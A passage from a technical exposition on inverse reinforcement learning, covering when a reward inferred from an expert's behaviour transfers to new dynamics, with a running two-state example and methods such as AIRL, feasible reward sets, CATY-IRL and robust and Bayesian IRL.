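The shaped reward from earlier gives 0 for pressing "move" in A or "stay" in B, and −0.9 for the other two presses. In the rewired environment, an agent that plans with this reward presses "move" in A, receives 0, and stays in A. It repeats this forever, because no press gives more than 0. Its value under the true reward is 0.

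| What the agent uses | What it does from A | True value |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, (0, 1) | Goes to B and stays there | 9 |
| Ng and Russell's margin reward, (−1, 1) | Goes to B and stays there | 9 |
| Reward shaped by the optimal value | Stays in A | 0 |
| Log-probability reward | Stays in A | 0 |
| Reward with "stay" anchored at zero | Stays in A | 0 |
| Copy of the expert's button presses | Stays in A | 0 |

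All five rewards make the expert's policy optimal in the original environment, but three of them do no better after the rewiring than copying the expert's button presses.

Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to attaching the shaping term to an action, since the term no longer cancels out if the action's effect changes. The −0.9 for pressing "stay" in A is the loss from arriving in B one step late, and it is correct only while "stay" keeps the agent in A. A shaping term computed from the state the agent actually reaches would still cancel out in the rewired environment.

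Whether staying in A is a mistake depends on the true reward. If the expert disliked departing from its routine, an agent that kept pressing "move" in A would be doing what the expert wanted. The original data don't determine the true reward, so an agent needs an extra assumption or extra data to transfer the reward correctly.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One such assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, not on which button the agent presses. This is enough in the two-state example, because if B has a higher reward than A, an optimal agent tries to spend as much time as possible in B, whatever the buttons do.

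With more states, a perfect expert's behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined. Suppose the expert heads for the best of three states. Its route may not show whether the second-best state is nearly as good or nearly worthless, and this difference matters in a new environment where the way to the best state is risky.

Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a person who brings the same private reward to many tasks, such as a driver's courtesy towards pedestrians. Each task adds a known reward of its own, for instance for parking the car. They proved that two state-only rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment, with every possible task reward added, if and only if they differ by a constant. (Without the task rewards, doubling a reward would leave the optimal policies unchanged too.)

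They also showed that a researcher who can choose the tasks can find the private reward quickly, even from a perfect expert. In the two-state version, the expert can never leave A, which has a reward of 0, and in B it can either stay or go to A. Suppose the researcher knows that the private reward of B is between −1 and 1. In the first task, the researcher adds nothing to B. If the expert stays, its private reward for B is at least 0, and the researcher adds a penalty of 0.5 to B in the next task. If the expert still stays, the private reward is at least 0.5, and the next penalty is 0.75. Every demonstration halves the remaining range, so after ten of them the range is about 0.002 wide. One task can test every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states.

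If the agent can't choose the tasks, it may never learn the reward, because the same task might come up every time. If that happens, the agent doesn't need the reward, since it can repeat what the expert did. For this setting, Amin and colleagues let the agent propose a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than $\epsilon$. They show that the agent makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ such mistakes however the tasks are chosen, where $d$ is one less than the number of states.

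### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues applied the state-only restriction to simulated robots. They call a reward "disentangled" from a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics in the set. This amounts to ε-transferability with ε = 0. Their main theorem assumes a soft-optimal expert, a true reward that depends only on the state, and dynamics that link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these conditions, any state-only reward that explains the expert's policy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it works under all dynamics.

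In the two-state example, A and B are linked because the agent can reach either one from A. The corridor described earlier can break the links, because each state inside it has only one successor.

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

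Here $D$ is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert, and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, so $f$ must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. For the noisy expert in the two-state example, $f$ is −0.34 for the better action in each state and −1.24 for the other. This is the log-probability reward that failed the swapped-button test.

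AIRL avoids that failure by splitting $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping term built from $h$. In the example, $g$ = (0, 1) and $h$ = (12.41, 13.41) give the required values of $f$. Here $g$ is the true reward, and $h$ gives the soft values of the two states, which depend on how the buttons work. To transfer the reward, the researcher keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

In one experiment, Fu and colleagues trained on a simulated four-legged robot that runs forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −58.8 and didn't move the robot forwards. In another test, they moved a wall in a small maze, and only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently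 reached the goal. State-action rewards led the agent back along the old, now blocked path.

A state-only reward can't penalize hard braking or fuel use if those depend on the action and not on the state. The restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still requires the true reward to be state-only for it to be recovered up to a constant.

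### Watching the expert in two environments

If the reward may depend on the action, a second environment can supply the missing information. The noisy expert, which is soft-optimal with $\alpha = 1$, presses "move" in A 71 percent of the time in the original environment. After the rewiring, it would press "move" in A only 29 percent of the time if it wants to be in B, but still 71 percent of the time if it has the shaped reward. Observing the expert in the rewired environment can therefore distinguish the two explanations.

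It also rules out every other explanation, apart from adding a constant. A reward that fits the expert in the original environment differs from the true one by shaping with some potential $\Phi$. If it fits in the rewired environment as well, the same difference must also come from shaping with some potential $\Psi$ under the new wiring. The two expressions have to agree for each button in each state:

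| Button | Shaping, original wiring | Shaping, new wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Move in A | $0.9\,\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)$ | $-0.1\,\Psi(A)$ |
| Stay in A | $-0.1\,\Phi(A)$ | $0.9\,\Psi(B) - \Psi(A)$ |
| Move in B | $0.9\,\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)$ | $-0.1\,\Psi(B)$ |
| Stay in B | $-0.1\,\Phi(B)$ | $0.9\,\Psi(A) - \Psi(B)$ |

Let $x = \Phi(B)-\Phi(A)$ and $y = \Psi(B)-\Psi(A)$. Subtracting the "move in B" row from the "move in A" row gives $1.9x = 0.1y$, and doing the same with the "stay" rows gives $0.1x = 1.9y$. So $y = 19x$ and $x = 19y$, which is possible only if both are zero. Each potential is therefore the same in A and B, so the shaping adds the same constant to every reward.

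Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this calculation into a general test for soft-optimal experts. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $|S|$ be the number of states. Two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if and only if

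$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

The left half of the matrix generates every change that shaping can make to the reward in environment 1, and the right half does the same for environment 2. Shaping can add a constant to the reward in both environments, so the rank is always less than $2|S|$. If the rank is $2|S| - 1$, adding a constant is the only undetectable change the two environments share. For the two button layouts, the matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 3, so the test succeeds.

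Cao and colleagues had already found an equivalent condition, but it involves all possible pairs of value functions and is hard to check. Rolland and colleagues tested their own condition on 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair satisfied it. Two versions of a 10 × 10 grid also satisfied it, differing only in the probability that a move went astray (0.4 and 0.2).

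The environments can even have identical dynamics if the experts have different discount factors, because a patient expert and an impatient one weigh immediate and later rewards differently. In the two-state example, observing two noisy experts with different discount factors and the original buttons would determine the reward up to a constant. The dynamics must meet the same condition that allows a state-only reward to be determined from a single expert.

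### Transfer without full identification

Sometimes no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what the agent does. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it likes rain for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable up to a constant if the state includes such an "exogenous" variable. These variables are common in economics, where firms treat demand and prices as given.

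A liking for rain doesn't affect what the agent should do in a new environment either, as long as the agent can't control the weather there. So a reward can transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if watching a third expert there wouldn't rule out any more rewards. They also express this condition as a comparison of ranks, so anyone who knows the dynamics of all three environments can check it before trying the reward.

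They tested it on a grid with wind, where the state includes the wind's direction and each gust pushes the agent one square. After four experts with different wind patterns, a fifth added no information. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it gave the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the exogenous variable was productivity. Two experts faced productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the transfer condition held for a third environment with shocks of 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, they recovered all three weights exactly.

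### A reward with the wrong sign

These results assume that the researcher knows the experts' action probabilities exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample that shows how badly the results can fail without exact knowledge. It has the same two states and true reward as the running example, with a soft-optimal expert and a discount factor of 0.9, but different dynamics.

In the first environment, the next state is A with probability 0.75 whichever button the agent presses, so the expert presses buttons at random. In the second, the next state is A with probability 0.25, except that pressing one of the buttons in state A raises this probability by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

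The negated reward gives −1 in B instead of 1. It explains the expert perfectly in the first environment, because an agent with this reward would also press at random. It explains the expert almost as well in the second. With β = 0.01, the expert presses the special button in A about 49.8 percent of the time, and an agent with the negated reward presses it about 50.2 percent of the time. An observer would need to watch roughly 200,000 presses in A to tell the two apart with 98 percent reliability.

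In a third environment, where one button keeps the agent in A and the other sends it from A to B for good, planning with the negated reward loses about 4.81 in true value. An agent that starts in A and tries to avoid B loses about 9.6, while one that starts in B loses nothing because its choices there have no effect. The average is 4.81 when the agent is equally likely to start in either state.

The rank condition is either met or not, and here it is barely met. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with the angle between two subspaces, one for each environment. An environment's subspace, such as a line or a plane, contains the changes to the reward that an expert's behaviour can't reveal. With imperfect data from one environment, the researcher knows only that the learned reward is close to the true one in every direction except those of the subspace. The learned reward therefore lies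 in a strip around the true one, and with two environments it lies where their strips overlap. If the strips cross at a right angle, the overlap is a small square, but if they are almost parallel, it is a long sliver, and the learned reward can be far from the true one.

The angles between two subspaces are called principal angles. The smallest is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the second-smallest, $\theta_2$, is the one that matters. If both experts are within $\hat\epsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics with

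$$\epsilon = \frac{\hat\epsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. For the original and swapped buttons, $\theta_2$ is about 84 degrees, and dividing by the squared sine multiplies the error by 2.2. For the counterexample with β = 0.01, the angle is about 0.4 degrees and the factor is nearly 100,000.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid where the wind blew north for one expert and east for the other. Stronger wind made the angle larger. They then tried the learned reward with the wind blowing south, and in a windless grid with the action buttons shifted round, a bigger version of the swapped-button test. In both tests, the reward transferred better when the angle was larger.

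The guarantee is very weak because its constants grow exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$ when the model uses the ordinary entropy bonus. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\alpha = 1$, the exponential terms alone multiply to about two trillion. This is a worst-case bound, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far it can be improved. The angle is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the actual loss.

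### What a single environment can guarantee

Skalse and Abate proved that observing an expert in one environment may not be enough to tell which policies are better in another. They allow rewards to depend on the state, the action and the next state. If the dynamics of the two environments differ at all, then under any of the three standard models of behaviour, there are two rewards that fit the expert's behaviour equally well in the old environment but rank all policies in opposite orders in the new one.

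They illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an agent that tries to go right does equally well under either. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent always moves straight right, and gets 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. The swapped buttons are an extreme case of the same problem, because pressing "stay" in A never led to B in the original environment but always does after the rewiring.

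A change in the discount factor can cause a similar problem. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can go to its destination directly or through an intermediate state. Suppose $0.9X$ is added to the reward for entering the intermediate state and $X$ is subtracted from the reward for leaving it. For an expert with a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, they make the detour worth $0.05X$ less, so with a large enough $X$ the agent will avoid the detour however good it really is.

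Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a small change in the environment causes only a small loss when the rewards are limited in size. If all the candidate rewards lie within a distance $D$ of each other, a reward learned from one soft-optimal expert transfers to nearby dynamics with an error that depends on $D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old dynamics and the new.

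The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate put no limit on the size of the hidden changes. In the detour example, if the detour was originally worth 2 more than the direct route, $X$ has to exceed 40 to reverse the agent's choice. A researcher who knows that no reward is larger than 10 can rule that out. But a limit on size doesn't help with a big change such as swapping the buttons, because the shaped reward that failed the test contains nothing larger than 0.9.

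### Choosing where to watch the expert

If demonstrations are hard to obtain and environments are easy to change, the learner should choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates. A robotics laboratory, for example, can quickly change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this case. The learner has a fixed list of possible dynamics and a limited number of demonstrations, and its objective is to minimise its worst loss over the list.

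Their method first collects demonstrations from each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then computes how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and takes the next demonstration from the environment with the strongest response. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase the worst loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. Errors can remain in unlisted environments that depend on parts of the reward that none of the listed ones reveal.

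One experiment used sets of ten generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, it tested each method on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, in hundredths of a unit of value, for sets where the environments were about equally different from each other and for sets where the differences varied.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
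|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Active choice helped most when some environments differed more than others, because taking turns wastes demonstrations on environments that reveal almost the same thing. It made no difference when the environments were all equivalent.

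The rows for a single environment count against the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without learning a reward, lost less in new environments than IRL did with the same kind of data. IRL did better only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

Villin and colleagues also tested their method on 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Without the warm-up, it reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good.

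So far the evidence comes only from simulated experts in small environments with a finite number of states. The analysis assumes that the expert is soft-optimal with a known amount of randomness, but Villin and colleagues show that the guarantees still hold, with an extra error, when this assumption fails.

### Using data from the new environment

A learner may have no expert in the new environment but plenty of ordinary data about how it works. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the old environment and plan with it in the new one, but any error in the estimated reward then carries over into the plan. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves the equations for both environments together. The joint solution includes a correction that cancels the leading effect of an imperfect fit in the old environment, but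 it doesn't cancel errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment.

They compared the two approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The old and new environments differed in their dynamics, discount factors and amounts of randomness. With 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one, joint estimation reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.74. The loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. An error in the estimated values affects the policy only if it changes how the actions compare, and both approaches chose nearly the same actions. The improvement therefore matters more for predicting how well patients will do than for choosing their treatments.

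Joint estimation also does not resolve the ambiguity of the reward. Hao and colleagues resolve it in advance by fixing the reward of a reference action, which in the simulator is giving no treatment. In the two-state example, fixing the reward of "stay" at zero produced a reward under which the agent remained in A after the buttons were swapped. The agent would still remain there if that reward were estimated more accurately.

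## A fourth goal: describing every reward that fits the behaviour

Setting a reference action's reward to zero selects one of the many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, but the behaviour gives no reason to prefer that one. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) proposed postponing the choice. They aim to learn the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. If the expert is optimal, the set includes the true reward, and a researcher can apply a selection rule later, when the purpose of the reward is clearer.

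With state-only rewards, the Ng-Russell condition already describes the whole set, which in the two-state example is $R_B \ge R_A$. If the reward may also depend on the action, Metelli and colleagues show that a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \zeta(s,a)$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state, and $\zeta$ is zero for the expert's actions and any non-negative number for the others. $V$ is then the expert's value function under $r$, and $\zeta$ is how much lower the value of each other action is than that of the expert's actions.

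### What it means to learn a set

To use the formula, a researcher has to find out which actions the expert takes and what the dynamics are. The position of the zeros in $\zeta$ depends on the actions, and the terms in $V$ depend on the dynamics. A mistake about either gives the wrong set, so a theory of learning the set needs a way to measure the error.

Researchers usually measure the error in an estimated set with the Hausdorff distance, which is the larger of two gaps. The first is the largest distance from any reward in the true set to the closest reward in the estimated set, and the second is the same with the sets swapped. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a researcher wrongly records that the expert stays in A. Only constant rewards make it optimal to stay in both states, so the estimated set is the line $R_A = R_B$, while the true set is the triangle $R_B \ge R_A$. Every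 constant reward is in the triangle, so the second gap is 0. But the triangle also contains (−1, 1), and the closest constant reward, (0, 0), differs from it by 1 in each state, so the first gap and the Hausdorff distance are both 1. Both gaps are needed because an algorithm that returned every possible reward would get a perfect score if only the first counted.

Metelli and colleagues measure the gap between two rewards by how much the optimal action values differ in a second environment, where the researcher plans to use the reward. They assume that the researcher can ask for a sample anywhere, which means naming a state and an action and seeing both a next state and what the expert would do. If the expert never randomises, one query per state reveals its policy, and nearly all the samples go into estimating the dynamics. To get within $\epsilon$ in both directions with high probability,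 it is enough to have on the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma')^2(1-\gamma)^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed, and $\gamma'$ is the discount factor of the second environment. For the two-state example with $R_{\max} = 1$, both discount factors at 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, that comes to about 32,000, which is a lot for four buttons. Metelli and colleagues describe this as the first sample bound for IRL, to the best of their knowledge. They also give an adaptive version, which needed less than half as many samples as uniform sampling to get close to optimal performance in a chain of six states.

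The guarantee means that any reward selected from the estimated set is close to some reward in the true set, but that reward need not be the expert's. To get a result about transfer, Metelli and colleagues also assume that every reward that is feasible in the first environment is feasible in the second. State-only rewards satisfy this assumption when the buttons in the two-state example are swapped, because the condition is $R_B \ge R_A$ under either wiring. If rewards can depend on the action, the assumption fails, because the penalty for leaving the routine fits only the first wiring. More recordings from the same environment won't fix this, but recordings from other environments shrink the set of feasible rewards, and Villin and colleagues choose environments for that purpose.

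### When the data cover only part of the environment

Most researchers can't query an expert whenever they like. They have a fixed set of recordings, perhaps with a second set from another policy that tried a wider range of actions. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) adapt the feasible set to this situation, first by changing its definition. They no longer require the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, only to achieve the best value from the initial state, so what the expert would do in states it never visits doesn't matter.

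That removes only one of the two gaps in the data. To know whether the expert's policy is the best, a researcher has to know where the other actions lead. If the expert never tries them, no amount of data from the expert's policy will show this, so the true set of feasible rewards cannot be learned. Lazzati and colleagues replace it with two sets that the data determine. The inner set is the largest learnable set that contains only feasible rewards, and the outer set is the smallest learnable set that contains all of them.

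Suppose the only recordings in the two-state example are the expert's own, so they do not show what happens after "stay" in A or "move" in B. Any state-only reward with $R_B \ge R_A$ is certain to be feasible, because the agent has to start in A and the expert spends all the remaining time in B, so neither unseen action could lead to a higher return. The inner set is therefore the familiar half-plane. The outer set is the whole plane, because every button might lead to B, in which case the expert had no choice and could have any reward, including (1, 0). If the buttons are known to be deterministic, a single recording of somebody pressing "stay" in A and remaining there shrinks the outer set to the same half-plane, because under a reward such as (1, 0) the expert should have done the same.

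With a limited number of recordings, both sets are estimates. PIRLO, one of the two algorithms in *Offline Inverse RL*, ensures with high probability that its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains every feasible reward. It needs more data than the other algorithm, IRLO, but a designer can use its two sets to check a hand-written reward. A reward in the inner set fits the expert's behaviour, one outside the outer set doesn't, and the data are inconclusive for any reward in between.

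### Why the set is out of reach in large environments

The sample bound grows with the number of states, so it is far too large for a car or a helicopter. No algorithm can remove this dependence in general. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a lower bound on the samples any algorithm needs. The proof uses a family of environments whose feasible sets are far apart in Hausdorff distance, and the number of environments in the family is exponential in the number of states.

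Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this by assuming structure. In a linear MDP, for example, rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of $d$ known features, and some algorithms need an amount of data that depends on $d$ and not on the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proved that even in a linear MDP, the data needed to estimate the feasible set still depends on the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a simple proof, which works as follows.

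A game has a million starting positions and lasts one move, left or right. Moving left gives a reward of $\theta$ in every position, and moving right gives 0, so $\theta$ is the only unknown. If the expert moves left in all million positions, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it moves right in even one, left and right must be equally good there, so $\theta$ has to be 0. An algorithm that has seen the expert move left in 999,999 positions still can't determine whether the feasible set is the whole interval from 0 to 1 or only the point 0.

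The trouble comes from not knowing the expert's policy. When the policy is given in full, Lazzati and colleagues have an algorithm for which the amount of exploration needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Another obstacle is that the set contains infinitely many rewards. One inequality describes them all in the two-state example, but in general an algorithm can't list them.

### Scoring a reward by how nearly it fits

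One move to the right in a million is little evidence that the expert is indifferent. If $\theta = 1$ and all positions are equally likely, that move lowers the expert's average payoff by one millionth. Yet the feasible set excludes the reward with $\theta = 1$, just as it excludes a reward under which the expert does everything wrong.

Lazzati and colleagues propose to grade rewards instead. The non-compatibility of a reward is the best value achievable under it minus the value of the expert's policy:

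$$\bar{C}(r) = \max_\pi V_r^\pi(s_0) - V_r^{\pi_E}(s_0)$$

This score is the expert's suboptimality under $r$, which the traditional goal requires to be zero. The feasible set consists of the rewards that score 0. In the two-state example, the score of a state-only reward is $9(R_A - R_B)$ if A has the higher reward, and 0 otherwise.

| Reward (A, B) | Best value from A | Expert's value | Non-compatibility |
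|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.99) | 10 | 9.91 | 0.09 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The feasible set excludes the last three rewards. Non-compatibility distinguishes (1, 0.99), under which the expert is nearly optimal, from (1, 0), under which the expert gets only a tenth of the reward it could get.

However, (1, 0.99) is (1, 0) multiplied by 0.01, with 0.99 added to both states. Neither operation changes how policies rank against each other. An agent trained on either reward stays in A forever and earns nothing under the true reward. Shrinking any reward enough makes it nearly constant, so it scores close to 0 and counts as nearly compatible, whichever states it favours. Lazzati and colleagues restrict rewards to between −1 and 1, which stops a reward from getting a worse score by being multiplied up, but shrinking it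 can still improve its score. Comparing two scores requires a fixed unit, such as money, or a rule such as dividing each reward by the difference between its largest and smallest entries. Under that rule, (1, 0.99) also scores 9.

The score is more informative when the expert has more options. In an example from *Reward Compatibility*, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, and scores 0.01. Another gives 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two, and scores 1. Both rewards range from 0 to 1, so the difference in their scores isn't due to scale. But if the first candidate's values for cake and soup are swapped, its score is still 0.01, because the expert only ever chose the muffin and its behaviour doesn't show which of the other two it would prefer.

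### CATY-IRL

An algorithm can compute a score for one reward without describing the whole set. Lazzati and colleagues therefore restate IRL as a classification problem, in which an algorithm is given a candidate reward and a threshold $\Delta$ and decides whether the reward's non-compatibility is at most $\Delta$. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL (from "compatibility"), does this in four steps.

1. Explore the environment, with no reward in mind, until the estimated dynamics are good enough to plan for any reward that might come up later.
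2. Take a candidate reward and add up what it would have paid on each of the expert's recorded trajectories. The average estimates the expert's value.
3. Use the data from step 1 to estimate the best value achievable under the same reward.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and accept the reward if the difference is at most $\Delta$.

Testing another reward requires repeating only the last three steps. If each estimate is within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth, the score is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, so only rewards that score within $\epsilon$ of the threshold can be wrongly accepted or rejected. A researcher who is more worried about rejecting a good reward than accepting a bad one can raise the threshold by $\epsilon$.

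For tasks that last $H$ steps, and a failure probability of at most $\delta$, these amounts of data are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Environment | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, no further structure | $\frac{H^3\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^3\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{\epsilon^2}\left(\lvert S\rvert+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ |
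| Linear MDP with $d$ features | $\frac{H^3 d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^5 d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ |

The second row doesn't contain the number of states. In the game with a million positions, the score of a positive $\theta$ is $\theta$ times the fraction of positions where the expert moves right. About a thousand randomly chosen positions are enough to estimate that fraction to within 0.03, while learning the feasible set would take all million.

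Checking only a few rewards takes even fewer expert trajectories. For a ten-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the proof uses about 880 expert trajectories to check one reward and 2,260 to check a thousand. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, in finite environments without further structure, no algorithm can classify all possible rewards with substantially less exploration. They didn't test CATY-IRL empirically in the 2024 paper, and they acknowledge that linear MDPs are too strong an assumption for many real problems.

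Without exploration, the earlier difficulty returns, because the best achievable value depends on actions that nobody has tried. *Reward Compatibility* therefore gives each reward two scores, the lowest and the highest that any dynamics consistent with the data would produce. If the only data are the expert's own recordings, (0, 1) scores 0 on both, while (1, 0) has a lowest score of 0 and a highest of 9. The framework also covers experts whose suboptimality lies in a known range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) likewise takes a feasible-set approach to imperfect demonstrators.

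### Acting on a set of rewards

A robot needs a single policy, so someone eventually has to derive one from the set of rewards that remain. Different rewards in that set may lead to different policies.

Suppose two candidates are left in the two-state example, the reward for being in B and the penalty of 0.9 for each departure from the expert's routine. Once the buttons are swapped, they recommend opposite things:

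| Policy from A, buttons swapped | Loss if the expert wants B | Loss if the expert wants its routine |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay there | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in A | 9 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once and do one or the other | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Most IRL algorithms take whichever feasible reward their selection rule returns and plan as if it were the true one. In the table, the resulting loss is either 0 or 9, with no indication of which. When Metelli and colleagues tried four rules on 200 randomly generated environments, picking a feasible reward at random did worse than maximising a margin, matching features or maximising entropy. With more data, the error from the random choice approached zero more slowly, probably because many feasible rewards barely distinguish good actions from bad.

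Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend guarding against the worst reward in the set. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ when the true reward is $r$, they choose

$$x^* \in \arg\min_x\,\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\, L(r,x)$$

In the table, this is the coin toss. The worst remaining loss, 4.5, shows how poorly the data suit the decision, and a designer who can't tolerate a loss that large has to collect more data.

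Their experiment concerns a simulated person called Alice, who values balls, squares and triangles at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm must estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right along a three-lane road to one of always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39. The algorithm is given one demonstration and five comparisons between policies or trajectories, but not her reward. Rewards consistent with all six give answers between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary consistent reward could be wrong by 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers.

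The robust choice depends on the loss. Suppose the decision is to name a reward, and the loss is its distance from the true one. In the two-state example, with state-only rewards between −1 and 1, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The zero reward, (0, 0), minimises the worst-case loss over this triangle, but it is useless for choosing a policy.

Guarding against the worst case also requires a limit on the size of the rewards, because multiplying a feasible reward by a thousand leaves it feasible and increases the loss. The limit affects the decision. If the routine-loving reward in the table were ten times larger, the coin would have to come up "stay in A" ten times out of eleven. The worst case is also hard to compute in general for planning in a new environment.

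### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A less gloomy approach is to average over the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward before seeing any behaviour, and update it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(r\mid\text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r)\prod_i \pi_r(a_i\mid s_i)$$

The product is the probability that an expert with reward $r$ would have taken the recorded actions. Ramachandran and Amir assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, so an action that would be a mistake under $r$ makes $r$ less likely without ruling it out.

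In the two-state example, suppose the candidate rewards (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) have equal prior probabilities and $\beta = 1$. The expert presses "move" once in A and then "stay" four times in B. Each press has a probability of 0.71 under the first reward, 0.5 under the second and 0.29 under the third. After these five presses, the posterior probabilities of the three rewards are about 85, 15 and 1 percent.

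To choose a policy, one doesn't have to plan separately for each reward. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many rewards is its value under the average reward:

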